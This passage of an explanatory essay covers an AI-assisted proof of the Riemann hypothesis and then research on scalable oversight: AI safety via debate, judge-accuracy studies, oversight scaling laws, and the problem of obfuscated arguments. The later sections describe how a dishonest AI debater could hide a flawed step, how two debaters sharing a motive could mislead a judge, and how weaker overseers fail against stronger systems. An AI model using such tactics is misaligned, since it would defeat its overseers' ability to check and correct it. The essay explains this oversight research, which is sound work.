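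Mathematicians understand part of the argument. It comes from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses *multiplicity*, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2, which one can detect by taking derivatives, because the function and its first two derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers don't have derivatives in this sense, so Alpöge and Claude instead used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using about √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 steps if X is a million.

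According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large themselves. These requirements conflict, since a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000.

The proof's overall structure is also clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate about sums over prime numbers and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from that estimate. Human accounts of the hard estimate are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from several AI systems, reduces it to 13 simpler hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but also leaves an essential bound unproved.

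Twelve days after the announcement, mathematicians could explain why the estimate would imply the Riemann hypothesis but had not written a complete explanation of why the estimate was true. They had representational access to the whole proof but a psychological grasp of only part of it. Twelve days is a very short time to study a major proof, so this is no reason to think the rest is beyond them.

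Computers may help people understand the argument, but explanations are harder to check than proofs. Root.cz mentions two accounts of the argument in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and the other of 1,155. AI did much of the work of preparing them, and nobody had yet completed an independent human review. Lean can confirm that every step in a formal proof is valid, but it cannot check whether an English explanation gives the real reason the proof works. A fluent explanation could therefore convince readers that they understand the proof when they don't.

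Another AI proof of November 2026 was much easier for people to follow. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Its research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had passed Lean's checks and that human experts had read and understood it. A machine can therefore find a proof that people had long failed to find, using only ideas they can understand.

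### Judging a debate between stronger machines

Lean can't check the answers to most questions people ask. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend.

In a simple case, a judge can settle a dispute between two machines about a calculation far too long to follow, provided that one of them is telling the truth. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with 10¹⁵ steps. The judge asks both what the result was halfway through. If they agree, the mistake must be in the second half, and if they disagree, there must be one in the first half. The judge then divides that half in two and repeats the question. After 50 questions only one step is left, since 2⁵⁰ is greater than 10¹⁵, and the judge can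 check it by hand.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate using human debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. The judges chose between two answers to a question about the story, and the debaters could show them short quotations from it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

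In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with AI language models. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker AI models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because more persuasive models might have been better at misleading people.

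But these judges lacked information rather than ability. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, and they could easily understand a genuine quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters' main advantage was greater ability. Debate still worked better than listening to a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the weak judge answer alone.

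Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They gave AI models Elo-style ratings, like those of chess players, for several games in which one side oversees the other. They then estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher, even if it could use a series of intermediate overseers. The estimates were about 52% for debate and 10% for a game in which the overseer has to find a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code.

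Debate can also fail when an argument is too long for either side to find the flaw in it. A dishonest debater might present 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. An opponent who has to pick a step at random for the judge to examine has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking the bad one. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

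All these experiments need an answer key to show whether the judge was right, but many of the questions people would most like to ask a greater mind don't have one. If it recommended a way to organise society for the next thousand years, nobody could look up the correct answer or reduce the question to a final step that a person could check. Two machines could debate the plan, but the only result would be the judge's opinion. If both machines had the same reason to mislead people, the assumption that one of them was honest would also fail.

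### The gaps nobody has tested

The judges in these studies had most of the relevant concepts. The weak and strong students all spoke English. The grandmasters knew the rules AlphaZero played by and already understood ideas such as sacrifice, space and king safety. Mathematicians had understood what the Riemann hypothesis claims since 1859. A worm could not be a judge in any of these experiments, because it cannot form the idea of a graph, a proof or even a question.

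Results from the gaps researchers have studied are also hard to extrapolate. In the debates about stories, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but in the oversight games, stronger opponents made the overseers less successful. Either trend could change if the stronger side had concepts the weaker side could not learn.

Researchers could study a gap of this kind only if they understood the concept that the judge could not learn. They might use a small AI model as the judge, make sure that no amount of training could teach it the concept, test whether it could still tell honest experts from dishonest ones, and check its verdicts. They could not run the same experiment with themselves as the weaker judges, because nobody would know the correct answers.
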